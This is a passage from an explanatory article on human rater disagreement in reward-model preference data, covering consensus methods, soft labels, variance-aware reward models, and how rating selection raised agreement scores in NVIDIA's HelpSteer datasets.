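However, much of the 9.2% could be due to chance. Suppose the pools have identical preferences and any two raters agree on 70% of pairs, which is close to the rates in OpenAI's early projects. If ties are ignored and all pairs are equally hard, each rater gives the usual answer about 82% of the time. Two raters then both give it with probability 0.666 and both give the opposite answer with probability 0.034. The share of unanimous pairs on which two such groups contradict each other is:

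2 × 0.666 × 0.034 / 0.70² ≈ 0.092

That is the rate Jha found. Chance would produce fewer reversals if some pairs were much easier than others, because the unanimous pairs would mostly be easy ones. To measure how much of the 9.2% reflects a real difference between the pools, a project would need at least four raters from each pool. It could then compare how often two experts contradict two other experts with how often experts contradict crowdworkers.

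Some of the difference between the experts and the crowdworkers is probably real. When the crowdworkers' labels replaced the experts', the win rates of six AI models changed by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the models appeared equally often, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. Three language models used as judges also agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 points more often than with the experts. These judges may share some of the crowdworkers' tendencies, or the experts' verdicts may be noisier.

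Even so, both pools ranked the six models in the same order. A model's win rate is an average over thousands of comparisons, so a reversal in its favour on one pair can cancel a reversal against it on another. Luck also played a part, because only one of the five gaps between neighbouring models was large, at 11.1 points. The other four were under 3 points, about the size of the shifts, and Jha estimates that the two closest models, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping places.

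A longer ranking would be less stable, because more models would share the same range of win rates. Jha estimates that changing the rater pool has a 28% chance of moving at least one model in a ranking of six, and an 86% chance in a ranking of ten. Even when the ranking is stable, reversed labels affect a reward model trained on individual pairs, because each one trains the model to prefer the other response.

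### What a second pool can reveal

A second rater from the same pool can expose Dana's slip or Omar's taste for practical tips, but is likely to share Ines's preference for length. Adding more raters from that pool soon helps little, because the effective number of raters barely rises. A second pool can expose a bias that only the first pool has, because the two pools' ratings will then differ.

The *JABER* formula shows how much a second pool of raters without the first pool's bias can help. Suppose inspections by the first pool have left confidence in a label at 70%, and the second pool's raters have the same signal of 1 but no bias. Three passes from them would raise confidence to 98%, and a single failure would lower it from 70% to 46%. Any number of further inspections by the first pool would have left it at 70%.

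A second pool of raters can catch a bias only if they don't share it, and greater expertise doesn't guarantee that. Physicists would probably notice that a boiling point of 80 °C is wrong, but if they respond to length as the lawyers did, they could still prefer a padded answer that contains no errors. A developer would do better to look for that bias by changing the lengths of some responses, as Yang, Chen and colleagues did, than by hiring another pool.

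When two pools disagree, their ratings alone don't show which is right. Someone can look up the boiling point for the pasta pair, but on a question of taste there may be nothing to look up, and the pools can differ without either being wrong.

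## Disagreement that is not error, and ways of settling it

Majority votes, reviews and adjudication all reduce several people's opinions to one label. The case for doing this assumes that each pair has a right label, that a rater who chooses otherwise has made an error, and that more raters bring the combined label closer to the right one. If all three assumptions hold, a developer should resolve every disagreement by consensus before training.

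### Testing the case for consensus

The premises hold fairly well for the pasta pair. The guidelines put accuracy first and the boiling point is a matter of fact, so the raters who chose the longer answer were wrong. Only the premise about adding raters is doubtful, because most of the pool shares Ines's taste for length.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 of pairs on which raters can disagree without making an error. In one, the user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One response introduced itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other printed a database prompt and waited for a command. The right label depends on what the user wanted, which the raters don't know, so they can guess differently without misjudging either response. Adding raters would show which reading is more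 common, but only the user could say which was meant.

Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. People can firmly prefer opposite responses without anyone being mistaken. If 60% of the rater pool prefers the long answer, a majority of 101 raters will favour it about 98% of the time. Voting can show almost for certain which group is larger, but 40% of the pool still prefers the short answer.

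A third user asked for ideas for a video game in which players try to overthrow the US government. One response refused and the other helped. People who think a moral question like this has a right answer can accept that dissenting raters are in error. But they have little reason to think that adding more raters from the same pool would bring the result closer to the truth, since people in the pool may share moral blind spots.

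A defender of consensus can reply that the developer decides what counts as right. If the guidelines permit political violence in fiction, a rater who votes for a refusal to write it has made an error, and the usual checks can catch it. That is a good reason to write detailed guidelines. But the label then records the developer's policy, and agreement among raters shows that they can apply the policy, not that they or anyone else would have chosen it.

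### What raters disagree about

MultiPref has four ratings for each pair of responses. Each rater could call one response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs diverged. For HelpSteer2, they worked out each rater's preference from the helpfulness scores that person gave the two responses, and 24% of the pairs diverged. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

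These shares don't show on their own that people want different things, because one rater's mistake can make a pair count as diverging. Suppose four raters all prefer the same response in each pair, but each reports that preference only 82% of the time. Any two of them would then agree on about 70% of pairs, and, ignoring ties, the four would fail to be unanimous on 55% of pairs from random error alone. Requiring one strong preference would remove some of those pairs, but the 39% could still include many that diverge only because of error.

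The stronger evidence comes from the content of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 more pairs from each dataset. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
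|---|---|---|
| How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |
| How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Which meaning of an unclear prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
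| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than mistakes by raters. The table makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, because the researchers chose the causes themselves and agreed with one another only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A difference in length also doesn't rule out an error. The pasta pair, for example, would belong in both the "detail" and "errors" rows, since Ines's mistake reflected a real preference for long answers.

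Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models score two responses closer together when raters disagree about which is better. They trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict the average helpfulness score of each response. The model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 on diverging pairs, 1.34 on the most sharply divided pairs, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters had called a tie. The gap was therefore a little smaller on divided pairs than on clear wins, but still closer to the gap for clear wins than to the gap for ties. A chat model trained on such scores learns to favor one group's choice almost as strongly as if all the raters had agreed.

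The size of the gap also did not help identify the divided pairs. If someone picked one sharply divided pair and one agreed pair at random and guessed that the divided one had the smaller gap, they would be right between 40% and 49% of the time with the study's standard reward models, slightly worse than chance. Training on every rater's label separately, instead of on the majority label, made little difference.

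### Answers without a settled preference

Zhang and colleagues treat a rater's choice as evidence of what the rater prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues question this. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers. People often answer to be cooperative, even if they have no opinion.

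Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. A "non-attitude" is an answer with no preference behind it. A "constructed preference" is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. A "measurement artifact" comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misreading the task. The remaining answers express genuine preferences, though some are only partly formed.

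They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. Staff can show a rater the same item again, reword it, swap the order of the responses, or ask several questions about the same value. If the answers change, the rater probably had no settled preference. The tests can't detect a rater who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative".

In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, mostly concerning routine content such as greetings, and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Only one case seemed to show a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions cover only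 repeated ratings that differed, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. They also depend on the researchers' judgment about which content people can have a preference about.

The rewording test used seven pairs of prompts from PluriHarms. One rater scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 out of 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. In four of the pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful. One rater scored a story about children tormenting a stray cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. It is hard to think of a moral view that would explain both scores. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

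The best-known result, that filtering inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, relies on neither of these tests. To decide who was inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were drawn at random

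A low ratio means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The rater may have stable views, but may also be judging by topic. For example, a rater who gives about 90 to every prompt that mentions self-harm gets a lower ratio than one who gives 10 to a question about keeping a relative safe and 95 to a request for methods, even if the second rater would give the same scores next week. The filter may therefore remove some of the people who read the prompts most carefully.

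It also removes many people. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio and repeatedly drew groups of five. When they drew only from the more consistent half, the majority verdict differed from that of groups drawn from all raters on 17 prompts. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it differed on 11. Borderline verdicts can change whenever half the raters are removed, so the natural comparison is with removing a random half.

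Whether the filter removes noise or real disagreement depends on why the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower. Careless answers could produce this gap without any difference in values. A rater who would normally score a prompt at 80 but answers at random a third of the time will average 70, because random answers on this scale average 50. Filtering would then bring the results closer to what people really think. But the gap could also come from people who judge case by case and find many of the prompts harmless. Removing them would make the dataset stricter by excluding their point of view. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to remove an identifiable group. However, people can share an outlook without sharing any of those traits.

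A developer can check whether a rater's lenient scores are views or errors by repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If the rater gives the same lenient scores the second time, they are probably views and should stay. On a budget of $5,000, repeating 5% of the ratings would cost about $250.

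### Adjudication and discussion

Adjudication works best when the adjudicator knows something that the raters don't, as the physicist did about boiling points. On the necklace pair, an adjudicator can only add another preference, but the final label would look as authoritative as the one on the pasta pair.

Some teams therefore clarify the items and guidelines before they settle on labels. Chen and Zhang (2023) measure ambiguity and disagreement separately. They add context to ambiguous items and have people discuss the items they disagree on to produce new guidelines. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, did much of this clarification in advance. Five researchers labelled 6,501 items from Anthropic's preference data according to the human value each one expressed. After several rounds of discussion and practice, they coded 200 items independently and reached a Krippendorff's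 alpha of 0.85. They settled the occasional later dispute by discussion, by refining the definitions or by asking a third person to decide. Unlike a ruling on one item, a refined definition can also prevent similar disputes later.

Discussion can also help when most raters are wrong, which voting can't. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 20 difficult sentences. Crowdworkers had to decide whether each sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. Under the official rules, a national politician counts as living in the country, but someone who works in a city doesn't necessarily count as living there. Without talking to one another, workers gave an answer, wrote a reason for it, and then read an argument for the opposite answer and could switch.

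In a test on 10 of the sentences, workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, and those who went through all three steps were right 71% of the time. Workers who had to write reasons were already right 66% of the time before they read an opposing argument, so more than half of the gain came before that step. Writing a reason may make people check the rules, although Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that the two groups differed in ability.

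The full method asked for arguments only where they were needed and kept only workers who wrote relatively complex justifications. At equal cost, it reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a method like Dawid-Skene. Voting stopped improving after three or four workers because the majority was wrong on many of these sentences. The workers selected for their writing were about as accurate as others in their first answers but much better at deciding when to switch, so the 84% depends on who took part as well as on the exchange of arguments.

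In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired workers who had given different answers and let them respond to each other's reasoning in a live chat. On 23 questions, average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when workers read a single written counterargument. On word puzzles with 7 to 10 possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, but this test had only 12 workers and seven questions, and the researchers had chosen puzzles on which expert testers agreed about the best answer. A live discussion took 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counterargument and reconsidering.

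These experiments involved questions with right answers, but Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, also included questions that might not have one. Their 316 crowdworkers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence showed that someone had lived or died in a place. The researchers then put people into anonymous groups of three with one dissenter. After two rounds of typed discussion, each member privately gave a final answer and could choose "irresolvable" instead of either label.

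On the 25 sentences with known answers, discussion significantly improved individual workers' answers. Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without discussion, one of them after seeing who disagreed. Neither group improved detectably, but they had only 26 and 24 workers, so the study could have missed a modest gain.

Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were about nine times lower if everyone in a group blamed taste than if nobody did. However, members named the causes after the discussion, so some groups may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. Once the model accounted for these causes, disputes about sarcasm were no harder to settle than disputes about where people had lived or died.

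### Evidence or pressure

Raters can agree after a discussion because someone pointed to a rule they had missed, or because they were tired of arguing. Some results suggest that raters were persuaded. In the study by Schaekermann and colleagues, workers who only learned that others disagreed didn't become more accurate, so the gain in accuracy from discussion seems to have come from what people said. Chen and colleagues read transcripts of workers' discussions about where people had lived, and attributed 79% of the changes of mind to a convincing argument and another 18% to a better understanding of the rules. Transcripts are imperfect evidence of motive, though, because someone who simply gives in may also claim to be convinced.

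Bad arguments can also be convincing. In an early version of *MicroTalk*, weak arguments led almost as many workers to abandon right answers as sound arguments led to adopt them. In a later comparison by Drapeau and colleagues, workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading a better-written one by the researchers. The share of changed answers that became right didn't differ detectably between the two.

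Schaekermann and colleagues also looked for pressure from the majority. Groups that began split two against one settled on the majority's answer about half the time, and the researchers take this as evidence that people weren't just following the majority. But the other half includes both groups that stayed divided and groups that adopted the dissenter's answer. If 50% of groups chose the majority's answer, 10% chose the dissenter's and 40% stayed divided, the result would be the same, even though groups would have chosen the majority's answer five times as often as the dissenter's. Even that wouldn't prove pressure, because two people who agree are more likely to be right than one who doesn't.

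Incentives also affect how raters settle disagreements. Schaekermann and colleagues offered workers 50 cents for each disputed case on which the whole group chose the expert's answer. That can encourage careful argument when a question has a known answer. But paying raters to agree on the necklace pair would mostly reward whoever gave in first.

A team that uses discussion can limit the pressure by collecting final ratings in private and letting people say that a dispute can't be settled. It should also keep the independent ratings from before the discussion. Some participants in *Cicero* brought arguments from an earlier partner into their next discussion, so one person's idea, good or bad, can reach a whole group of raters.

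### Training on the whole distribution

Instead of settling a disagreement, a developer can keep it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts "hard" labels, which record one winner, with "soft" labels, which record how the raters' answers were distributed. If three of four raters prefer response A, the soft label is 0.75. The standard reward-model loss needs only a small change:

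loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

Here p is the share of raters who prefer A, and d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p, so a three-to-one vote for A pulls the scores towards a gap of 1.10, and an even vote pulls them together. With a majority label, the three-to-one vote counts as p = 1, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. A developer can also draw one rater's answer at random each time the pair comes up in training, which makes the average target p. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares these two methods with the distribution of raters' answers held fixed.

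A few raters give only a rough estimate of the distribution. If a population is evenly divided, four raters chosen at random will be unanimous one time in eight, and the observed share has a standard error of 25 percentage points. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that older research on how many labels to buy aimed for an accurate majority vote, not an accurate distribution. CIFAR-10H, an image dataset that researchers have used to train on distributions, has about 51 labels per image, which would reduce the standard error to 7 points.

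An ordinary reward model also can't distinguish indifference from division. If everyone finds two responses equally good, the scores should be equal. If half the raters love A and hate B, while the other half feel the opposite, the scores should be equal again. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore have the reward model predict two numbers for each response, a mean reward r and a spread s:

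probability that a rater prefers A = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Like σ, Φ converts a number to a probability, but it uses the normal distribution. A larger spread moves the probability towards 50% even if the means are far apart.

Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged. For example, the probability is 76% whether the means differ by 1 and each spread is 1, or the means differ by 2 and each spread is 2.

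Fang and colleagues solve this by giving each response two extra labels, called anchors. One records whether the response is above a low standard of quality, and the other whether it is above a high one. Suppose the low standard is 0 and the high standard is 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low standard and a 50% chance of passing the high one, its mean must be 1 and its spread 1. If the chance of passing the low standard is only 69%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Two standards are enough because they give two equations for two unknowns, the mean and the spread.

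They trained small reward models on several datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P, in which the model has to pick the preferred response. The table shows accuracy for models built on Llama-3.2-3B, with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Training method | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
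| Majority label | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Vote shares, one score | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Vote shares, mean and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Vote shares, mean and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Keeping the vote shares, on its own, helped in three of the four columns but lowered RewardBench accuracy by more than 4 points on MultiPref. Predicting a spread without anchors didn't help consistently either. The large gains came with the anchors, whose labels didn't come from the human raters. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger model's labels for each response rather than from a better account of human disagreement. Giving the same extra labels to a reward model trained on majority votes would help to separate the two effects.

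These benchmarks also have one correct choice per pair, so they give a reward model little credit for predicting that people are divided. Zhang and colleagues measured that ability directly. Their own models predicted a mean and a spread, and were trained on the shares of raters who reported a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. These models picked the preferred response about as accurately as standard models. They distinguished sharply divided pairs from agreed ones 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, compared with 40% to 49% for standard models, but still missed many divided pairs.

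### One policy for users who differ

Supporters of consensus reply that, however carefully a developer records the disagreement, the model still has to respond in some way when a user asks about the video game. If it helped on a random 60% of occasions, the same request would succeed one day and fail the next, which would satisfy neither group. On this view, recording a distribution only postpones a decision that the developer could make at once by using the majority label.

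The reply shows that a developer needs a decision rule, but the rule doesn't have to be a majority vote. One alternative, from Fang and colleagues, is to rank responses by a low percentile of their predicted rewards instead of by the mean. Suppose response A has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 2.0, while B has a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.5. At the 25th percentile, A scores −0.35 and B scores 0.46, so this cautious rule picks B, which fewer people would strongly dislike. When Fang and colleagues used such rules to choose among sampled responses, a separate, larger reward model scored the chosen responses more highly.

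Different kinds of disagreement also call for different rules. A model can ask the database user what they meant, and it can give a short answer about necklaces to people who like short answers. On questions of harm, a developer may have the model refuse if a sizeable minority of raters see a serious danger. Applying that rule requires the vote shares, because a majority label is the same whether the vote was 95 to 5 or 55 to 45. A developer who has kept the individual ratings can change the rule later without paying for new ratings.

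But vote shares describe the raters, who may differ from the model's users, and they include answers from raters with no settled preference. A 60–40 split might reflect two groups with firm views or many people guessing. Having the same raters judge the same responses again can help distinguish these cases, and a developer who plans to let minorities influence the model's behaviour has particular reason to do so.

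The tests developers run on models can also penalize responses that follow a sensible rule. Language models often act as judges in these tests. Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge declared a winner on 74% of the diverging MultiPref pairs, about as often as on pairs where people agreed. On unclear prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several possible meanings and 6.9 to responses that asked the user which one they meant. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the ones that complied.

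## The HelpSteer datasets: what added raters and reviews did to agreement

NVIDIA has explained how it combined several people's ratings into single labels for its HelpSteer datasets. It moved from one rater per response to at least three, and reported how much the raters agreed at several stages. Agreement rose a great deal, but much of the rise may have come from choosing which ratings to keep.

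### From one rater to at least three

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the dataset. An in-house language model wrote four responses to each of 10,459 prompts, and about 200 people in the United States scored them. These raters had passed an English test and a training course that ended with 35 practice responses. One rater scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The data vendor, Scale AI, then put every annotation through at least two human reviews and automated checks, and NVIDIA ran its own checks on delivery. The final dataset has 37,120 scored responses, about 11% fewer than four per prompt would give.

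Each response in this version has only one rating, so nobody can calculate agreement between raters. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.383, but it measures agreement among 12 volunteers who ranked the answers of finished models, not among the dataset's raters.

HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters, with at least three for each response. If the raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated the sample. Samples had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth got five ratings, assuming every sample got either three or five. Each rater now scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which made the scores easier to compare. Scale AI again reviewed each annotation at least twice.

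Because both versions had the same minimum number of reviews, comparing them can't show what reviewing adds.

### How agreement rose in HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues reported how well raters agreed at three points in HelpSteer2's development. They used quadratic-weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives the most weight to large differences between ratings.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
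|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After process changes | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After post-processing | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Coherence has a low kappa partly because most responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4.

Between the first and second measurements, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as whether a coherent response has to fit the earlier turns of a conversation. Scale AI also reviewed the annotations and removed those of raters it distrusted or who often disagreed with others. Where a sample had more than three ratings, only the three that agreed most stayed in the data.

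Wang and colleagues don't report how many labels the reviewers changed or rejected, and they had no comparison group of unreviewed samples, so the reviews may have corrected many errors or almost none. Kappa could have risen either way. To isolate the effect of reviewing, they would have needed to leave a random part of the data unreviewed and check both parts against known answers. Comparing agreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a reviewer who checks all three ratings of a response can make them more similar without making them more accurate.

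Removing raters who often disagree with others has a similar problem, because kappa rises whether those raters were careless or, like Ruth, checked facts that most other raters had missed.

Scale AI and NVIDIA excluded about half of all annotations. The rules about closest ratings and disputed samples explain only part of this. At an average of 3.41 ratings each, 100 samples have 341 ratings. Keeping three ratings per sample and then dropping a tenth of the samples leaves 270, a loss of 21%. Other steps must have removed the rest, nearly 30% of all annotations, but the published account has no breakdown of them.

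### Agreement that selection produces

Suppose five raters each choose between A and B by tossing a coin. At least three of them must make the same choice, so if staff keep the three closest ratings for each pair, the kept ratings always agree. Kappa rises from 0 to 1, although the labels are still random.

HelpSteer2's procedure was milder. It used a five-point scale, so the three scores it kept could still differ. Only samples whose initial ratings varied widely, about a fifth of the total, got extra ratings to choose from.

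Even so, a rule of this kind can produce high agreement from meaningless scores. Suppose each rater picks a score from 0 to 4 at random. There are 125 equally likely combinations of three scores, and 65 of them (52%) have a spread of two points or less. Quadratic-weighted kappa can be written as:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between raters / average squared gap expected by chance)

Among those 65 combinations, the average squared gap is 1.54 between two raters and 3.08 between two scores drawn at random. Dropping the other 60 combinations therefore raises kappa from 0 to 0.50. The table also shows the result if staff instead collect two more random scores for those 60 and keep the closest three of the five.

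| What staff do with random scores | Samples kept | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all sets of three | 100% | 0.00 |
| Drop sets with a spread of more than two | 52% | 0.50 |
| Add two scores to those sets and keep the closest three | 100% | 0.67 |

The last figure is close to the 0.706 that HelpSteer2 reached for helpfulness after its process changes, so a kappa of about 0.7 is weak evidence of reliability when staff have chosen the ratings because they were close together. HelpSteer2's raters don't appear to have been guessing, since guessing would have sent 48% of samples for extra ratings, not about a fifth, and produced an initial kappa near 0 instead of 0.465.

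The actual selection must also have been less thorough than in this calculation, because about 10% of HelpSteer2's samples were still disputed. Any five scores from 0 to 4 include three within two points of one another, so if staff had picked the closest three for each response separately, no sample with five scores would still have been disputed. Staff may have kept the same three people for both responses, or some ratings may already have been missing.

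NVIDIA dropped those samples in post-processing, which raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791. If raters' helpfulness scores for either response in a pair were more than two points apart, NVIDIA removed both responses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps can reflect personal preference as well as misunderstanding, and describe the two-point limit as a balance between keeping data and reducing noise.

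Removing the widest gaps between raters' scores lowers the average gap, so kappa rises unless the remaining scores also become much more alike overall. Three scores that span more than two points, such as 0, 1 and 3, have an average squared gap of at least 4.7. Before the filter, the average squared gap for helpfulness was about 0.95, judging by its kappa and the standard deviation of 1.27 in the final scores. Dropping a tenth of the samples would then raise kappa to about 0.77 if only one response in each dropped pair was disputed, and to about 0.83 if both were. The reported 0.791 lies between these figures, so the filter can account for the whole increase without any rating becoming more accurate.

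The other attributes support this reading. The filter used only helpfulness ratings. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness in this dataset. It rose by 0.041 for coherence, which is less closely related to helpfulness, and by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which are hardly related to it. If the dropped samples had mainly been rated carelessly, agreement on verbosity should have improved more.

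The same comparison suggests that the earlier process changes account for some of the improvement in agreement. Between the first two measurements, kappa for verbosity rose from 0.342 to 0.536. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so choosing the raters who agreed on helpfulness would probably not produce such a rise. Clearer guidelines, reviews or the removal of outlying raters could have. But staff may have considered all five attributes when they looked for the three closest ratings, in which case selection could also explain the rise.

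### The same ratings before and after selection

After scoring the two responses, HelpSteer2's raters also compared them directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and reported how much raters agreed before and after selection. Raters used the same six-point scale as Ines but could also declare both responses invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

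Wang and colleagues raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.843 by keeping only the three closest ratings for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs where those three spanned more than two points. For example, if four people gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped.

The remaining ratings were averaged and rounded to a whole number, which gave 22% of pairs a final score of 0. For instance, ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, so a two-to-one vote was recorded as "no preference". Removing the pairs that scored 0 raised kappa again, to 0.878, and left 7,118 of the 9,125 pairs that had passed the first filter.

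Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 entirely through selection. No one rated anything again, and no reviewer corrected a label.

These figures also bear on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, because the same people gave both kinds of rating in the same task. The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489, close to the 0.465 for helpfulness at the start of the project, so clearer guidelines and reviews may not have made the raters agree much more before any selection. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two scales measure different things and the raw preferences include extra ratings that staff requested because people disagreed, which lowers agreement.

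Errors that most raters share can pass all these filters. The closest three ratings of the pasta pair span a single point, so the pair would stay in the dataset with the wrong label and help raise the dataset's kappa. In the filtered data, raters also preferred the second response slightly more often than the first (41.6% of pairs, compared with 36.5%). Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the last response people read made a stronger impression. High agreement doesn't help show which explanation is right.

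### Reward models trained on the two versions

NVIDIA also trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on each version and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The HelpSteer model scored 66.1% and the HelpSteer2 model scored 88.8%. NVIDIA also trained the base model on two older datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the volunteer-made Open Assistant.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
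|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |

The 22.7-point gap is large, but the datasets differ in much more than the number of raters. About half of HelpSteer's prompts came from Scale AI and the rest from templates, with an emphasis on business tasks such as summarizing a supplied text. The prompts were single requests averaging 2,492 characters. More than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They averaged 713 characters, and about 29% had several turns.

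The responses also changed. One model wrote all the responses in HelpSteer, while those in HelpSteer2 came from several generations of NVIDIA models, an outside model and human writers. HelpSteer2's responses were three times as long on average, and the newer models generally wrote better answers. Training on HelpSteer2 therefore gave a reward model more examples of the difference between good and excellent answers, which is what Chat-Hard tests.

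Rating two responses in succession may also have helped. HelpSteer's raters scored each response independently, but a rater who has just given one response a 3 can decide by comparison whether the other deserves a 2 or a 4. This could make the difference between the two scores more informative, even with a single rater.

The table is another reason not to credit the extra raters with the whole gain. Every HelpSteer annotation had at least two reviews, yet HelpSteer's reward model scored below those trained on HH-RLHF and Open Assistant, two datasets that Wang and colleagues later described as having limited quality controls. Evidently the choice of prompts and responses, or some other difference, can matter more than careful checking. About four-fifths of HelpSteer2's lead over HelpSteer also came from Safety and Reasoning, which HelpSteer2 didn't set out to cover. On ordinary chat, HelpSteer's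 model did slightly better, although both scores were already above 90%.

The test setup may also have favoured HelpSteer2. Its reward model predicted all five attributes, and Wang and colleagues combined them into one score using weights they found by search, including a negative weight on verbosity. They reused the same training settings for the older datasets instead of tuning them for each one. NVIDIA later stopped using RewardBench. In some RewardBench maths problems, for instance, right and wrong answers are formatted differently, so a model can pick the right one without checking the maths.

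A later experiment held the prompts, responses and raters constant. Wang and colleagues trained their best type of reward model on the filtered preferences, and it scored 93.7% on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7% when they put back the 10% of pairs with wide disagreement, and to 92.3% when they also used every rating instead of the closest three. This is better evidence that selection helped on the benchmark, but the effect is about a point, far smaller than the gap between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2.

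Even that point is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues chose among several saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, which makes all the reported results somewhat optimistic. In another run, they removed 42 training prompts that shared some wording with the benchmark, and the score fell by 0.4 points, the same drop as when they used every rating. RewardBench also can't show what a model loses when its makers discard pairs that people reasonably disagree about.

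### HelpSteer3-Preference and its two vendors

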